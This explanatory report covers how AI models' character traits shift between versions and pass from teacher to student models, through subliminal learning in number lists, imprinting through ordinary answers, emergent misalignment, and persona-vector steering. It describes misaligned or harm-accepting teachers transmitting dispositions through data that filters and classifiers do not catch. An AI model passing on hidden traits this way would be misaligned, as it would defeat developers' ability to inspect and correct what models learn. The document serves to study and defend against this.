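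The best-known dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests and retired it in February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and concluded that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace what users valued in the old one. Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy.

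Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same short system prompt and the same scripted messages in 14 emotional conversations, five times each. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10. The three models did not differ significantly in empathy, which averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 versus 8.41 for GPT-4o) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 versus 9.70).

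Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. This is possible, but an empathy score may not measure everything users meant by "empathy". Some people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, which the six scores did not measure. The test conversations also started without a custom persona or memory of earlier chats, so the results can't show what happened to companions that users had shaped over months.

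## Traits passed on by training one model on another's outputs

A persona file or a memory store is passed to a new model as text. A developer can also try to move an agent's behaviour into another model's weights. An exact copy of the weights has both the model's knowledge and its tendencies, because the same numbers hold both. Whether one can be passed on without the other becomes a question only when someone trains a model further.

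The usual case is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Suppose the bicycle shop wants a smaller, cheaper model and trains one on thousands of Wren's old emails. The shop wants the new model to have Wren's knowledge of repairs but not Wren's reserve, so before training it deletes every line that sounds curt. Recent experiments suggest that the new model could still pick up some of that reserve.

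### A preference passed on through numbers

In April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a student can acquire a trait from training data with no visible connection to it. They call this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment as follows:

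1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as owls, and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. The student, which starts as the same model without the special prompt, trains on these lists. The researchers then ask it for its favourite animal.

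A control student trains on numbers from a teacher with no assigned favourite, which shows how much the training alone changes the answers.

In the original study, GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Traits passed through code as well as numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

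The reproduction used open models and broadly confirmed the finding, but the effect varied widely between models and traits. Qwen2.5-7B showed the strongest effect, Gemma 3 4B a weaker one, and Ministral 8B almost none. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher had a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, against 0.06 percent for the control. But Qwen students whose teachers had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

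Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists from a teacher with the trait apart from lists from a control teacher, and it scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50.

### How the numbers carry a trait

A prompt about owls slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher might write. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the change for a response *r* as

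*G* = log *P*(*r* | *s*) − log *P*(*r* | *s*₀),

where *s* is the prompt with the trait and *s*₀ is a neutral one. Suppose the next digit must be 3 or 7. The neutral prompt makes them equally likely, and the owl prompt gives 7 a probability of 0.6. Each 7 then has a *G* of log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18, and each 3 has a *G* of log(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22. The owl teacher writes more 7s, so the average is

0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02.

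This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the prompt changes nothing. So although a single list may be evidence against the trait, thousands of lists together will be evidence for it. A student that starts as the same model links these numbers to owls in the same way, so learning to write the numbers can also move it towards a preference for owls.

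Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that most of this transfer occurs along a single direction in the activations. They made a steering vector by comparing the teacher's activations under the trait prompt and a neutral prompt. This vector closely aligned with the shift that training produced in the student's activations. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference.

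The steering account also helps to predict which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals in Qwen, how strongly a vector made an untrained model name its animal correlated at .75 with the trained student's preference for that animal. For four animals, the vector had no such effect and the preference did not pass on at all. The account also fits the finding that teacher and student need to share a starting model. A vector's effect on the choice of numbers depends on the particular network, so training a different network on the same numbers need not make it prefer owls.

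But subliminal learning through numbers is fragile. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that same prompt, but in 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt.

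OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it isn't clear whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same limits. Because the effect depends on the prompt, a new SOUL.md might keep a hidden trait from appearing in the shop's student model, but a test under one prompt wouldn't show that the trait is absent under another.

### From favourite animals to personality

None of these experiments measured a Big Five trait in the student model. Most of the traits they tested were favourites, such as a favourite animal. A model can name a favourite animal in one word, whereas conscientiousness covers many kinds of behaviour. Cloud and colleagues call their traits simplistic, according to Nature Asia.

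Related preferences tend to pass on together. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher model a favourite from 30 options in a category such as colours, then measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each option. In 75 percent of 900 cases, another option gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 56 percent an option from the same group did. When the teacher's favourite was vermilion, the log-probability of "red" rose by 10.89 and that of "vermilion" by only 0.16, multiplying its probability by about 1.2. If personality traits behave similarly, a careful teacher might produce a student that is calmer or more agreeable but hardly more careful, and a test of carefulness alone would miss the change.

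A student can also become more likely to mention the subject of its teacher's trait without adopting the teacher's attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares teachers that love something with teachers that hate it. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students of teachers that hated it. But the students of crimson-hating teachers still gave the word "crimson" a higher probability than the original model did. A student of an anxious teacher might similarly mention worries more often without making more anxious decisions.

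The closest experiment to a Big Five test is in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), where small student models wrote invented syllables or numbers and a judge model scored them. The judge was prompted to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and a paired judge to prefer polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students saw none of the judges' text and learned only from the scores. After 80 training steps, the students' preferences had reliably moved in 6 of 12 combinations of trait, student and carrier (syllables or numbers), four times towards the judge's preference and twice away from it. Rudeness and harshness resemble low agreeableness, so such a trait can apparently be passed on through scores alone, but not dependably.

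### Ordinary answers that carry a disposition

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on correct answers to science and reasoning questions, which is closer to normal practice than using lists of random numbers. They first trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when that helped it reach its goal, and another to avoid such harm. Both copies answered the same questions, none of them about safety, and Tang and Yen then trained smaller students with different base models on the answers. The table shows how often two of the students chose the safer option in new workplace scenarios.

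| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the students reproduced most of the difference. The students also improved on the knowledge test that matched their training, which means they gained both knowledge and a disposition from the same answers.

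The last column comes from a second experiment. A divergence token is one where the two teachers would choose different next words after the same text. These tokens made up about 2 percent of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training reduced the gap without significantly lowering the students' scores on new science questions. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the teacher's influence.

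These students didn't share a starting model with their teachers. Transfer may still have occurred because different models process word choice in English answers more similarly than they process a slight excess of 7s. Transfer was weaker from a second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, and Granite picked up almost none of the difference between them. The students had picked up one kind of caution, but they didn't differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests.

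When a model is trained on logs of another agent's work, it can pick up habits that are visible in those logs. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding model trained on its runs. The student learned the teacher's full range of actions but used them in a less varied way. Wren's logs would show the second calendar check, so a student trained on them could learn the check by imitation.

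### Training for knowledge that changes character

A model can also acquire a trait that nobody tried to teach it and that its teacher, if it had one, lacked. In emergent misalignment, models that learn to write insecure code start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* attributes this to a shift along an "evil" direction in the activations, which is apparently easier for training to produce than a change limited to writing insecure code. Han and colleagues found that models reported higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism after alignment training.

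Evidence that training on ordinary subject matter changes Big Five traits is weaker. In *Experiences Build Character*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained 11 copies of the base model Llama-3-8B on about 69 million tokens each, from sources such as court decisions, medical papers and programming forums. They gave each copy a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and concluded that such training produces distinct, stable personalities.

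The scores hardly support that conclusion. No trait moved by more than 0.42 points on a five-point scale, while answers to the items for a single trait had standard deviations above 1. Extraversion fell in all 11 copies, which suggests that the extra training lowered it more than any particular subject did. Base models also answer questionnaires unreliably, and most of these scores were close to the midpoint, where random answers would put them. The legal model's drop in openness, from 3.13 to 2.77, may be real, but the study contains no behavioural test of it.

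Training on unsafe material can change the scores much more, sometimes only under certain conditions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that learned to associate unsafe data with an invented word. When the word was in its system prompt, the model scored lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness, higher on extraversion and neuroticism, and close to the maximum on narcissism and two other "dark" traits. Without the word, its scores on the dark traits stayed low. These were only questionnaire answers, but a questionnaire given without the word would have missed the change.

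### Predicting and limiting the change with persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits that software can build from a short description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that a later project used their method to make ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each dimension.

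Developers can use a persona vector to detect a shift in a model's character during training and to help predict one. They compare the model's activations on the replies in the training data with its activations on its own replies to the same prompts. If the training replies lie further along the vector for sycophancy, for example, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that the vectors predicted the shifts that narrow training produced.

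Such predictions seem to work better for whole data sets than for single examples. Liu and colleagues, who used the measure *G* instead of persona vectors, found that an example's score correlated at only .05 to .27 with its immediate effect on the student. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group, the group's average score correlated at .77 to .85 with how far the student moved along the trait direction after 200 steps.

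Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, a way to prevent the shift by adding the trait's vector to the model's activations during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using data that strongly encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, training on this data raised trait expression to between 89 and 100 percent. The table shows the results at the strongest steering they tried, along with the share of attacks that got the model to produce harmful content.

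| Model | Trait | Trait expression with steering | Successful attacks, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

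Stronger steering had little effect on ability, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU varying by at most 2.1 points. But steering only partly suppressed the traits, and the hallucination vector changed the models' response to attacks far more than it changed hallucination. That side effect was beneficial here, although in Llama the sycophancy vector made attacks slightly more successful. Each figure comes from a single run, and the training data were much more extreme than a shop's emails.

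Liu and colleagues instead penalised the student during training whenever it moved too far along the trait direction. In their test with a misaligned teacher, this cut malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent with little loss of accuracy on the number task. Both methods require the developer to name the unwanted trait in advance. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* also leaves open whether a model's map of traits stays the same during fine-tuning, so a vector from the original model may become less accurate as training goes on.

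### What filtering leaves behind

Blocking the most obvious signs of a trait can make it appear in other forms. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a teacher model that it loved snails and asked it for numbers. When they blocked all digits, it wrote "snail". When they blocked that word, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they blocked the word's first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". Blocking only particular digits often made another digit unusually common.

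Filtering number lists still reduced the transfer of traits to students, to about a quarter under the widest ban that Kim and Choi tested. The outputs of two teachers remained 81 percent as different as before, so much of the remaining difference didn't carry over to the students. Changing the small circuit that put the trait into the teacher's output halved the transfer without any ban.

Careful rewording doesn't fully prevent transfer either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned animal preferences from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, even after strict content filtering, though transfer was strong for only two of the five animals. A trait can even come from the choice of examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs of answers so that training on them would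 make a model sycophantic or misaligned. These effects occur in different student models, even though the teacher writes none of the text.

Training can therefore partly separate knowledge from character, but deleting explicit mentions of a trait doesn't guarantee that the student won't learn it. The shop would have to test the student against a control, because any training can change how a model writes. It could train one student on Wren's edited emails and another on replies that Wren's model wrote to the same customers without SOUL.md or Wren's notes. If the first student writes shorter emails to new customers than the second does, the editing has left some of Wren's reserve in the data.
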